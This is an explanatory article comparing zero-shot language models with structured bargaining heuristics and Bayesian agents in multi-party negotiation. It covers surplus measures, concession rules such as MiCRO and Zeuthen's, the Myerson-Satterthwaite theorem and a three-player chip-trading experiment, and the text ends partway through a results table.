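# How well zero-shot language models negotiate among many parties, compared with structured bargaining heuristics

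## What is being compared, and how a shortfall is measured

Multi-party negotiation is bargaining among three or more parties with mixed motives, meaning that they gain by agreeing but disagree about which agreement is best. Examples include a company's budget round and a family deciding who takes over the business. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?* gives a larger example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016. More than 170 countries spent seven years negotiating cuts to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Wealthier nations agreed to freeze production sooner than developing ones.

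Long before chatbots existed, computer scientists wrote programs for bargaining among many parties. These programs follow explicit procedures, often built for one kind of game. A large language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT, can start making offers with no preparation beyond a plain English description of the situation. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, list contract negotiation and the coordination of trade among the ways people already use these models. Whether the models bargain better or worse than the older procedures depends a good deal on what one measures and which procedure one compares them with.

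### Zero-shot negotiators and structured heuristics

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) uses "zero-shot" to describe a model that gets an instruction in ordinary language, with no demonstrations of the task and no changes to its weights. A zero-shot negotiator is therefore a general-purpose language model that receives only the rules, its own interests and the history of the talks. Any negotiating skill it has comes from its general training.

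Whether a model counts as zero-shot is a little unclear when it runs inside a scaffold, which is code around the model that stores memory, does arithmetic, checks moves or structures the model's reasoning. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without a scaffold that tracked the state of the talks and planned each round. A scaffolded model still has no training for the game, but a good result may owe as much to the scaffold as to the model. Models trained to bargain are more clearly not zero-shot. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in this way, first on sample negotiations and then by reward.

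A structured heuristic is an explicit procedure, written or computed in advance, for deciding what to offer and when to accept. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes one such program, lists the usual parts as a bidding strategy, an acceptance strategy, and a way of modelling the opponent. Some heuristics have no opponent model and are little more than a schedule of concessions, where a concession is an offer that is worse for the party making it than its previous one.

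### A site, a price and three parties

Suppose A, B and C have to choose a site, X or Y, and a price, High or Low. Each party adds up its points for the site and the price, and each has a minimum total.

| Party | Site X | Site Y | Price High | Price Low | Needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The last column holds the reservation values. A reservation value is the worst outcome a party should accept, because it can do as well without a deal. What a party gets above that is its surplus. (In some games there is no outside option to speak of, and researchers measure surplus from the party's starting position instead.) Writing u for a party's points from deal d and r for its reservation value, the surplus of party i is

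s_i(d) = u_i(d) − r_i

and the group's total surplus is the sum of these over all the parties. There are only four possible deals.

| Deal | Points for A, B, C | Total points | Surplus for A, B, C | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-High | 100, 30, 90 | 220 | +50, −30, +30 | 50 |
| X-Low | 70, 60, 60 | 190 | +20, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Y-High | 60, 70, 100 | 230 | +10, +10, +40 | 60 |
| Y-Low | 30, 100, 70 | 200 | −20, +40, +10 | 30 |

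Only X-Low and Y-High meet everyone's minimum. If the parties settle on X-Low, they collect 20 points of surplus out of a possible 60, so their share of attainable surplus is one third. (The share is the total surplus the parties reach, divided by the most they could have reached with full information.)

Measuring by raw points would hide this shortfall. X-Low earns 190 of 230 points, or 83%, but the parties could have had most of those points without negotiating.

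Pareto-efficiency misses the shortfall too. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change can help one party without hurting another, and X-Low passes: a switch to Y-High would help B and C but cost A ten points. In fact all four deals pass. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) includes the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract among its measures, and in this little game that distance would be zero for every possible deal. The measure is good at catching waste, where everyone could have done better. It cannot tell a small total from a large one. (The paper reports total welfare separately.)

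The result also depends on whether a deal must exceed each party's minimum or only meet it. X-Low gives B and C exactly what they need. Zhu and colleagues count a deal as mutually beneficial only if every party does strictly better than by walking away, which rules out X-Low and leaves only Y-High. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, replicated a six-party benchmark and found that the benchmark's text required deals to exceed the thresholds, while its code also accepted deals that equalled them.

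### What the third party changes

B will block X-High if all three must agree, but A and C can impose it if two votes are enough. A then gets 100, C gets 90, and B ends up 30 points below its reservation value.

In a two-party negotiation, either party can block a deal by walking away, but with three parties, the other two may still reach one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiparty Negotiations* slides (2014) note that the alternative to an agreement is often a deal among the others. Under majority rule, B's fallback is therefore whatever A and C would leave it, rather than 60, and it changes as alliances form and break.

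B can respond by offering C Y-High, which gives C 100 points instead of 90 and B 70 instead of 30. The MIT slides describe a classroom game in which an excluded party can always lure someone away like this, so no pair is ever safe. Here, by contrast, no other deal can win two votes against Y-High once B and C have settled on it. B needs a chance to make its offer, though. If A makes the only offer, C votes for X-High because it gives C 90 points, compared with 60 without a deal.

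The voting rule and the order of offers can matter as much as the negotiators' skill. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of GPT-4.1 play three representatives in games of this kind. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense, while unanimity passed two, both of which helped everyone. A count of agreements alone would favor majority rule because it leaves out whether each agreement hurt any group.

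### Four outcomes to measure

The deal rate is the easiest result to count, and many studies report it first. However, a high deal rate can be a bad sign, because sometimes no deal is the right result. If the minimums of A and B in the example were raised to 65, no deal would satisfy everyone. Bergemann and colleagues include such cases in their two-party tests and score separately whether an agent respects its own limit, how much of the surplus it captures and how often it reaches a deal.

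A group can reach deals more often and still gain less on average. Suppose one group reaches Y-High half the time and otherwise fails, while another reaches X-Low every time. The second group has a deal rate of 100%, compared with 50% for the first, but it averages a third of the attainable surplus while the first averages half.

Another measure is what one agent gets for its principal, the person or firm it acts for. For A, X-Low is the better of the two acceptable deals, with a surplus of 20 instead of 10, so an agent that steers the talks to X-Low has done its job for A even though the group falls short. Whether one wants agents like that is a separate question. Designers of heuristics also have to choose how much weight to give the group's result. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) presents a program built to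 maximise a weighted mix of its own utility and the group's, and notes that automated-negotiation competitions have made social welfare a separate category. A program tuned for one goal may do poorly on the other, so a heuristic's win means little until one knows which goal it was pursuing.

The division of the gain also needs its own measure. At Y-High, C takes 40 of the 60 points of surplus, and at X-Low, A takes all the surplus. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues supplemented their count of successful deals with the sum, minimum and product of the parties' utilities, partly to check that models were not raising the total by ganging up on one player. That check is useful for a deal like X-High, where the total of 220 points is close to the best available but one party gets only 30. The choice between points and surplus matters here too. The worst-off party has 60 points under both X-Low and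 Y-High, but the minimum surplus is 0 at X-Low and 10 at Y-High.

### Playing against copies and playing against others

Many experiments fill every seat with copies of the same kind of agent. This setup, called same-type play, measures how much such agents can gain as a group. It cannot show whether one kind of agent out-bargains another, because whatever one copy gains by bargaining hard, another copy loses.

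Suppose a stubborn agent in seat A holds out until the others accept X-Low, while an accommodating agent accepts Y-High. Three stubborn copies share 20 points of surplus, or about 7 per seat, and three accommodating copies share 60, or 20 per seat, so the accommodating kind looks far better when each kind plays only with copies of itself. But a stubborn agent in seat A gets 20 points when the other two seats hold accommodating agents, whereas an accommodating agent in seat A would get 10. Only mixed play, in which different kinds of agent bargain with or compete against one another, can reveal this advantage.

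Unequal seats complicate mixed play. Whoever sits in seat C gets 40 points from Y-High without needing any skill. Zhu and colleagues therefore had each model play both roles against every other model and corrected statistically for role and for who spoke first.

In two-party bargaining, a model can fall short of the human standard on one test and still bargain well against other models on another. Without a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% of the attainable surplus when it bargained with itself over a job offer, while pairs of business students reached 87%. It ranked first in multi-issue bargaining against other models, but the exact ranking is unreliable because its lead was within the margin of error. The two tests also used different scenarios.

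Efficiency among copies of the same model also does not predict efficiency among different models. In the most competitive setting of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% joint efficiency, while neither exceeded 68.2% when paired with a copy of itself.

### Four standards of comparison

A language model can fall short of a simple rule, a purpose-built optimiser, a theoretical upper bound or human bargainers, and falling short of one does not mean it falls short of the others.

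In the simple baseline that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote, each party in turn takes the deal on the table and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until it reaches its own threshold. Suppose A opens the example with X-High, which gives B 30 points when it needs 60. B stops at Y-High if it changes the site first, or at X-Low, with exactly 60 points, if it changes the price first. Both deals meet all three thresholds, so the rule has a perfect deal rate, but the random order of issues decides whether the group gets all of the surplus or a third of it. A model that reaches fewer deals than this rule might therefore still capture more of the surplus.

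A purpose-built optimiser has much more information about the game. The Bayesian agents of Qian and colleagues keep a probability for each set of values the other players might hold, rule out the sets that conflict with what those players accept or refuse, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. A language model's loss to such a program shows how much specialised knowledge helps, but not that a firm could write the program for its own negotiations, where it would not be given the distribution of the other side's preferences.

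Qian and colleagues compute the upper bound with a linear programme, a standard optimisation method, which sees everyone's private values and finds the largest total that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. Real bargainers can't see each other's values, and they have reasons to hide their own. If A can persuade the others that it needs 65 points, Y-High seems impossible, the parties settle on X-Low, and A doubles its own surplus while the group's falls from 60 to 20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when a buyer and a seller have private values, no trading rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part, without outside subsidy. We should therefore expect any negotiator to fall somewhat short of the bound. In large games, there may be no bound to measure against. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation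 Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) offers exact evaluation only for small games and compares methods with one another in larger ones, where no single approach performed best.

Human bargainers are the most natural standard of comparison, but also the least consistent. The people in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had just taken a negotiation course, while Qian and colleagues recruited theirs online. People also depart from theory in ways that are not obviously mistakes. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), students in groups of three divided a prize by majority vote. In theory, a proposer should find the weaker of the other two players, win that player's vote with a small share, and leave the third player with nothing. In one-round games, students at Caltech mostly did this, keeping 77% of the prize on average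 when they struck such a two-way bargain. In three-round games, where it is much harder to tell who is weak, they kept just over half. But given how the other students voted, those more equal offers were close to the best a proposer could have made.

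## How structured bargaining rules work, and what theory says of them

On each turn, a bargaining program must decide whether to accept the latest offer and, if not, what to propose instead. Most general-purpose rules base both decisions on the minimum value the program will currently accept. The program accepts any offer worth at least that much to it, and otherwise proposes a deal it values at about that level. The rules differ mainly in what makes the minimum fall.

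### Conceding by the clock

In the simplest rules, the level falls with time alone. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, designed rules of this kind for programs that would buy and sell services within a business. Their example came from British Telecom, where a price quote for a customer's network could require work from the sales, design, legal and surveying departments, plus outside firms that checked the customer's credit. Each department and firm would have a program that bargained over when to deliver its part, and sometimes over price or quality.

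Their version moves each issue, such as the price, along its own curve. Later programs often apply the same curve to the value of the whole deal, on a scale where 1 is the party's best deal. Writing r for the reservation value, T for the deadline and t for the time that has passed, the target is

u(t) = r + (1 − r)(1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

The target falls from 1 at the start to r at the deadline, and β determines how quickly it falls along the way. For a party with r = 0.4 and a deadline of ten rounds, half the time has passed after five rounds. If β is 0.5, the exponent 1/β is 2, and the target at that point is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.85. If β is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the target is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − √0.5), or about 0.58.

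| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Researchers call a program with β below 1 a Boulware agent, which concedes little until the deadline is close. A program with β above 1 is a conceder, which makes most of its concessions early.

Faratin and colleagues let a program base its concessions on other factors besides time. It could concede more slowly when it had many other sellers to turn to, or copy the size of the other side's recent concessions. It could also shift weight from one tactic to another during the talks, for example from standing firm to conceding as time ran out.

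A program that concedes on a schedule is easy to exploit. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*, explains that most successful entrants in negotiation contests assumed their opponent was conceding on a schedule, predicted the most it would concede, and refused to accept anything less. But if everyone plays this way, a stubborn program does best because the others adapt to its demands, so no rule is best against every opponent.

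### Weighing the risk of a breakdown

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 that ignores the clock. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, sets it out for two programs that make proposals simultaneously, round after round. Each program compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks collapsed:

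Z_i = (u_i(x_i) − u_i(x_j)) / u_i(x_i)

Here x_i is party i's current proposal, x_j is the other party's, and u measures surplus, with no deal worth zero. The party with the lower Z concedes enough that the other party must concede next. If their Z values are equal, both concede.

The economist John Harsanyi later interpreted Z as the chance of refusal above which it is no longer worthwhile for a party to hold out and gamble on the other side giving in. A party with a low Z can therefore justify holding out only when the other side is unlikely to refuse.

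Suppose A and B from the site-and-price example have to agree without C. Only X-Low and Y-High meet both their minimums. A proposes X-Low, which gives A a surplus of 20 and B none. B proposes Y-High, which gives each of them 10. A would lose half its surplus by accepting B's proposal, so its Z is 0.5. B would lose all of its surplus by accepting A's, so its Z is 1. A has the lower Z, so it concedes and they settle on Y-High.

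Multiplying the two surpluses gives the same answer. X-Low scores 20 × 0 = 0 and Y-High scores 10 × 10 = 100. A little algebra shows that the party with the lower Z always has the proposal with the lower product, so the rule leads to the deal with the highest product. Economists call that deal the Nash bargaining solution, after John Nash, and often use it as a standard for a good compromise, since a larger total and a more even split both raise the product.

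However, each party has to compute both values of Z, which requires knowing the other's payoffs. In most negotiations, the parties try to hide their payoffs from each other.

### Matching new offers

De Jonge's own rule, MiCRO, needs no knowledge of the other side at all. The name stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, and the rule works like this:

1. Before the talks begin, MiCRO ranks all the possible deals from best to worst for itself.
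2. On its turn, if the other side has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list.
3. If the other side has made fewer, MiCRO repeats one of its own earlier offers, chosen at random.
4. It accepts any offer at least as good as the lowest one it is currently willing to make, and it never goes below its reservation value.

MiCRO checks only whether the other side's offer is new, not how generous it is. An offer that is worse for the agent using MiCRO than the previous one may still be a concession by the other side, and MiCRO cannot determine whether it is.

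The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, or ANAC, has tested bargaining programs every year since 2010. Many entrants use machine learning to work out what their opponents want. De Jonge ran MiCRO against leading entrants from 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 in two-party negotiations, and each time it had the highest average score or tied for it. Against the top three from 2013, it averaged 0.68 and the runner-up 0.65. (The 2018 programs had been built for three-party talks and the 2019 ones for cases where a program knows its own preferences only in part, so the comparisons with 2012 and 2013 are the fairer ones.)

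Some of MiCRO's lead came from including matches between two MiCRO agents, which do very well together. Without those matches, its lead over the best 2018 entrant shrinks from 0.013 to 0.005, and it only ties with the best 2012 entrant. As an actual contestant, MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025).

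De Jonge argues that such a crude program can keep up with the best because the contests were too easy. When two MiCRO agents work down their lists together, they eventually reach a rank at which some deal is acceptable to both. De Jonge calculated how far each side's standards would have dropped by then in the 35 scenarios of the 2012 and 2013 contests. In 29 of them, both sides' standards were within 0.1 of what the Nash bargaining solution would give them, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though MiCRO only counts offers and calculating the Nash solution requires knowing everyone's payoffs.

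MiCRO's rule of trading new offers one for one works when both sides have about the same number of deals that they like at least as much as the Nash solution. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for the contest scenarios to have this symmetry, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. If one side has fifty favorites that it values almost equally, while the other likes its second choice much less than its first, the first side gives up almost nothing with a new offer and the second gives up a lot. De Jonge still considers modelling the opponent essential in general. He meant MiCRO to show when a test is too simple to distinguish clever programs from plain ones, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

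### Adding a third party

Programs that bargain in groups usually follow the stacked alternating offers protocol, which *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines formally. The parties take turns in a fixed order. One makes an offer, and the next can accept it, replace it with a different offer, or walk away, which ends the talks for everyone. A deal requires all the other parties to accept the same offer, one after another, by the deadline. ANAC adopted the protocol in 2015, with three parties and a limit of three minutes.

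Aydoğan and colleagues also tried a version in which all parties make offers and then vote on all of them. The votes give each party more information about the others but require more messages. When all three parties were programs that concede, the plain turn-taking version produced higher total welfare.

Clock-based rules work unchanged in this protocol because each program uses only the time and its own target. In the site-and-price example, if each party's target falls in a straight line from 100 points to its minimum, Y-High meets C's target immediately, B's after 75% of the time and A's after 80%, so a deal becomes possible with a fifth of the time left. X-Low would not satisfy B or C until the deadline.

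A simplified version of MiCRO also leads to Y-High. Every round, each of the three parties proposes one new deal, working from its best to its worst. They stop once there is a deal that all three have proposed.

| Round | A proposes | B proposes | C proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X-High (100) | Y-Low (100) | Y-High (100) |
| 2 | X-Low (70) | Y-High (70) | X-High (90) |
| 3 | Y-High (60) | X-Low (60) | Y-Low (70) |

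Y-High is the first deal to appear in all three columns, in round three, and it happens to have the largest total surplus. But the rule gets there using only the rankings. If site X were worth 160 points to A rather than 60, A's ranking would be the same and so would the outcome, with its surplus of 60. X-Low would now have a surplus of 120, all of it for A, and the group would have reached only half of what was attainable. (Many people would still call Y-High the fairer deal.)

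With more than two parties, the real MiCRO needs a rule for whose offers to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered matching the most active of the other parties, or the average, and rejected both. Two agents that matched the most active party would keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party conceded nothing and waited for a deal it liked. Their version therefore concedes only as fast as the slowest party. But a party that kept accepting an old offer was making no new ones, so the others could refuse to concede and the talks would stall. To prevent this, they counted accepting a new offer as a concession too.

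They then ran this version against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 contests, in every combination of three programs and in ten scenarios from 2015.

| Program | Average utility | Deal rate | Average utility when it made a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% | 0.875 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% | 0.817 |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% | 0.881 |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% | 0.765 |

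MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. Atlas3 almost always reached a deal but did worst overall because it conceded too much. The ranking also depends on the other negotiators. Against two AgreeableAgents, PonPoko scored 0.92 and MiCRO 0.86. Against one PonPoko and one MiCRO, a second MiCRO scored 0.63, the lowest of the four programs.

Zeuthen's rule is much harder to extend to more than two parties. With two parties, a concession is an offer that the other party likes better. With three, an offer can be better for one of the others and worse for the other. Endriss compares seven possible definitions of a concession. If a concession has to help at least one of the others without hurting any, the parties can get stuck with no legal concession to make. If it only has to help one, a party can switch back and forth between two offers forever. Requiring the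 offer's total value to the others to rise avoids both problems, but no party can check that without knowing what the offers are worth to everyone else.

Even with the definition settled, a rule for choosing who should concede can leave the talks stuck. In one of Endriss's examples, the first party proposes a deal worth 10, 9 and 9 to the three parties, the second proposes one worth 8, 10 and 5, and the third proposes one worth 8, 5 and 10. By conceding, the first party would lose at most a fifth of its payoff, while each of the others could lose half, so under a natural extension of Zeuthen's rule the first party must concede. But no concession it can make changes whose turn it is to concede, so the talks stall. The first party's deal also has the highest total payoff, 28 compared with 23 for each of the others.

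All of these rules also assume that everyone has to agree. *MOPaC* (2022) notes that existing protocols for multilateral negotiation require full consensus, and proposes one that lets some of the parties make a deal without the rest. In the version of the example where two votes are enough, B's best move was to win C over before A did, but neither a concession schedule nor a ranked list includes such a move.

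### What private information rules out

Better rules would still not guarantee the parties everything they could gain, because of the theorem mentioned in the previous section. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and probabilities of what it might be worth to the other. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then, without using outside money or leaving someone expecting to lose by taking part.

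The result covers every way of bargaining, from sealed bids to a long chat. Whatever strategies the buyer and seller would use, they could instead tell their values to a broker who plays those strategies for them. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, its original strategy could not have been its best one. It is therefore enough to show that no procedure in which both sides have good reason to report honestly is ideal.

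Buyers and sellers can both gain by misstating their values. A buyer who values the object at $90 is tempted to act like one who values it at $60 to get a lower price. To remove the temptation, the procedure has to leave the buyer a large part of the gain from trade. It has to do the same for the seller, and the gain is not large enough for both. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, an outsider would have to add almost $17 per negotiation to make an ideal procedure work, which is as much as the average gain from trade.

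Without a subsidy, the best any procedure can do in this case is to complete a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. This captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, while completing only 56% of the worthwhile trades, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

A very simple game reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. Neither has made a mistake, so an agent that misses such deals may still be bargaining as well as anyone can.

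The 84% figure does not apply to other games, and in some of them the impossibility result does not hold either, because the theorem requires a continuous range of values. For example, suppose the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with equal odds. Trading at $2 whenever both are willing is then perfectly efficient. Many test negotiations, like the site-and-price example, have a short list of deals and no cash payments, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

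Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that full efficiency is also sometimes possible when two parties negotiate over two assets instead of one. This can happen when each party owns one asset and the assets are worth more together, because both parties then strongly want to own the pair. If one party owns both of these assets from the start, full efficiency is again impossible.

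The effect of adding parties depends on what they are deciding. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, showed that the loss under the best trading procedures shrinks as traders join a market. A buyer who can't agree with one seller can go to another. But when a group must make a single shared decision, such as whether to pay for a public good, economists have found that the loss gets worse in large groups. Most multi-party negotiations are closer to the second case, since all the parties are bound by the same deal.

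The theorem also assumes that each side does the best it can for itself. Agents that state their true values even when lying would benefit them can reach every worthwhile deal, as long as they negotiate only with agents that do the same.

### What the rules need from their setting

Every rule described here requires someone to first model the negotiation as a game. Clock-based rules need numerical payoffs, as do the deal-improvement baseline and the Bayesian agents from the previous section. MiCRO needs only a ranking of the deals and the point in that ranking where walking away becomes better. This modeling is much easier for a firm that makes the same kind of deal thousands of times, as in freight, than for a family deciding who takes over the business.

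The rules also need a complete list of possible deals. British Telecom's programs could negotiate because their designers had based the agenda on the company's existing contracts, with set entries for terms such as price, timing and the penalty for a breach. In a conversation, A might offer to pay B's moving costs if B accepts site X. That deal isn't on the list of four, so a program working from the list can't evaluate it.

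If the deadline is unknown, T in the concession formula has to be guessed, and a wrong guess can prevent a deal. The late conceder in the first table planned for ten rounds. If the others leave after five, its last demand will have been 0.85, even though it would have settled for 0.4.

MiCRO does not use the deadline, but it needs time to make many offers. In the largest scenario that de Jonge tested, with 390,625 possible deals, two MiCRO agents always reached agreement within 80 seconds because they traded offers at computer speed. In a chat with room for ten offers each, neither would propose anything beyond its ten favorite deals.

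Finally, structured bargaining rules need a fixed protocol in which each message is an offer, an acceptance or an exit. "We might be able to live with Y if the price came up" is none of these, though a person or a language model would know how to respond to it.

Loose talk of this kind can also reveal that the parties agree on something. Faratin and colleagues retell a case in which a police officers' union and a city government discovered during negotiations that both wanted the police commissioner fired. In the researchers' model, a buyer and a seller want opposite things on every issue, so someone has to notice any shared wish and remove it from the negotiation before the program starts.

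## A laboratory game played by people, language models and Bayesian agents

In Qian and colleagues' experiment, three players trade colored chips only by making numerical offers and answering yes or no. Because there is no free-form conversation, a person, a language model and a purpose-built program can all play the same game.

### The chips and the rules

Each player starts with ten chips of each color, and there are two, three or four colors depending on the version. Everybody knows that a green chip is worth $0.50 to every player, so green chips work a bit like money. For every other color, each player draws a value between $0.10 and $1.00. The players know that all values in this range are equally likely, but they don't know what the others drew.

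Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. Both gain if the first player sells blue chips to the second for green ones at a price between those values. Each blue chip sold creates $0.70 of surplus, and the price determines how they split it.

The players take turns in a fixed order until each has made three offers, nine in total. In each offer, a player proposes to trade chips of one color for chips of another, such as nine green for ten red. The other two players answer at the same time and in private. If both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade, so players can't choose their partners. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold and all past offers and trades. At the end, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips, or nothing if the value has fallen.

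Each trade involves only two players, and the third keeps its chips. Being left out therefore does less harm than in the site-and-price example under majority rule, where A and C could push B below its reservation value. The third player can still miss a good trade if the partner it needed has already traded away the right chips.

More colors make the search harder. At the start of a two-color game, a player has on average about 37 possible offers that would benefit it and might also benefit someone else. With three colors there are about 121, and with four about 251. Qian and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best against all opponents.

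### The most a group could gain

The upper bound comes from a linear programme that knows everyone's values. Writing v_ig for the value that player i places on a chip of color g, and a_ig for the number of those chips the player ends up with, it chooses the final holdings that maximise

Σ_i Σ_g v_ig a_ig

The total number of chips of each color must stay the same, no player can hold a negative number of any color, and each player's chips must be worth at least as much to them as at the start. The bound is the maximum total value of all players' chips under these constraints, minus the total value of their starting chips.

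Suppose in a two-color game A values a red chip at $0.90, B at $0.20 and C at $0.60. If A ended up with all thirty red chips, the group would gain $10. But A has only ten green chips to trade. B needs at least four of them for its ten red chips, and C would give up at most five red chips for the remaining six. The upper bound on the group's gain is therefore $8.50.

In this solution A gets the entire $8.50, because it pays B and C exactly what their chips are worth to them. The bound measures the total gain, so a group could reach it while two of its members gained nothing.

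Real players face the private-information problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described. They also have only nine offers and can't choose their partners, two limits that the linear programme doesn't include.

### How the Bayesian agent chooses an offer

The Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every combination of values that the other players might have. It predicts that a player will accept any trade that raises the value of that player's chips and refuse all others. For each offer it could make, it then calculates

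expected gain = (its own gain from the trade) × (probability that at least one player accepts)

and it makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

Suppose A is a Bayesian agent and moves first in the example. If it offers nine green chips for ten red, it stands to gain 10 × $0.90 − 9 × $0.50 = $4.50. Another player will accept if ten red chips are worth less to it than nine green ones, so it must value a red chip at less than $0.45. For each of the two other players, the chance of this is (0.45 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 39%. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.61², or about 63%.

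| A's offer for ten red chips | A's gain | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green | $6.50 | 31% | $1.99 |
| 7 green | $5.50 | 48% | $2.63 |
| 9 green | $4.50 | 63% | $2.82 |
| 10 green | $4.00 | 69% | $2.77 |

Asking for fewer than ten red chips does no better, so A offers nine green chips for ten red. This is the best offer available, but it still has more than a one in three chance of being refused, so frequent refusals are not evidence that the agent is playing badly.

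B accepts and gains $2.50, while C refuses. A now rules out every value of $0.45 or more for B and every value below $0.45 for C, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If both had refused, A would have ruled out values below $0.45 for both, and its best follow-up would have been ten green chips for eight red.

The trade with B creates $7.00 of surplus, or 82% of the bound. Trading then ends, because A has only one green chip left and C values a red chip more than a green one. The group falls $1.50 short of the bound because A gave B nine green chips when B would have accepted about four, which A had no way to know. The agent also considers only one trade at a time, so it doesn't save green chips for later trades.

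### The people and the models

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each group of three played two games with different values, and 24 groups played each version, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 offers. Participants received $4 plus their gains from one of their two games, chosen at random. They earned $12.24 on average, so their bargaining substantially affected their pay. They did slightly better in their second game, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

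The researchers then gave the starting position of every human game to three copies of a language model, and to three copies of the Bayesian agent. The language models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both negotiated zero-shot with the basic prompt, which the researchers adapted from the instructions for people. In a second condition, the model wrote three possible offers, then picked one in a separate step.

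People had some help that the models lacked. As they prepared an offer, the screen showed what their chips would be worth after the trade and blocked offers they couldn't fulfil. The models were given the change in their wealth when they answered an offer, but had to calculate it themselves when they made one.

### Results by number of colors

The table shows the average share of the upper bound that each kind of group reached.

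| Group | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, deliberate prompt | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, deliberate prompt | 45% | 43% | 33% |

(In their main text, Qian and colleagues give ranges of 74–80% for the Bayesian agents and 42–45% for Gemini, which leave out the lower four-color results.)

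The Bayesian agents came first in every version. Their lead over people and GPT-4o was statistically significant with three or four colors but not with two. GPT-4o did worse as the number of colors rose, while the Bayesian agents did about as well with four colors as with two, so the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 19. An agent that compares every possible offer can gain more from doing so when there are more offers.

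The paper's abstract describes people and language models as reaching comparable surplus, and *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of research on negotiation, repeats this description. It fits GPT-4o but not Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did much worse than people in all three versions of the game. The two were leading models released within months of each other, yet they differed more from each other than GPT-4o did from the Bayesian agents, at least with two or three colors.

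Asking the models to deliberate helped little. GPT-4o's results changed by −1 to +4 points, but no change was significant. Gemini's results fell significantly, by 4 points, in the four-color game.

The Bayesian agents made most of their gains early and then levelled off as they ran out of good trades. People and language models gained more steadily through the nine turns, which suggests that the game ended while they still had profitable trades to make. A longer game might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not try one.

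### Generous offers and large ones

Groups with similar totals reached them through different kinds of trades. These are the averages for offers in the three-color game, with accepted and refused offers separated.

| Who made the offer | Own gain, accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers | Own gain sought, refused offers | Chips given per chip requested, refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
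| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | 0.94 | $3.39 | 0.78 |
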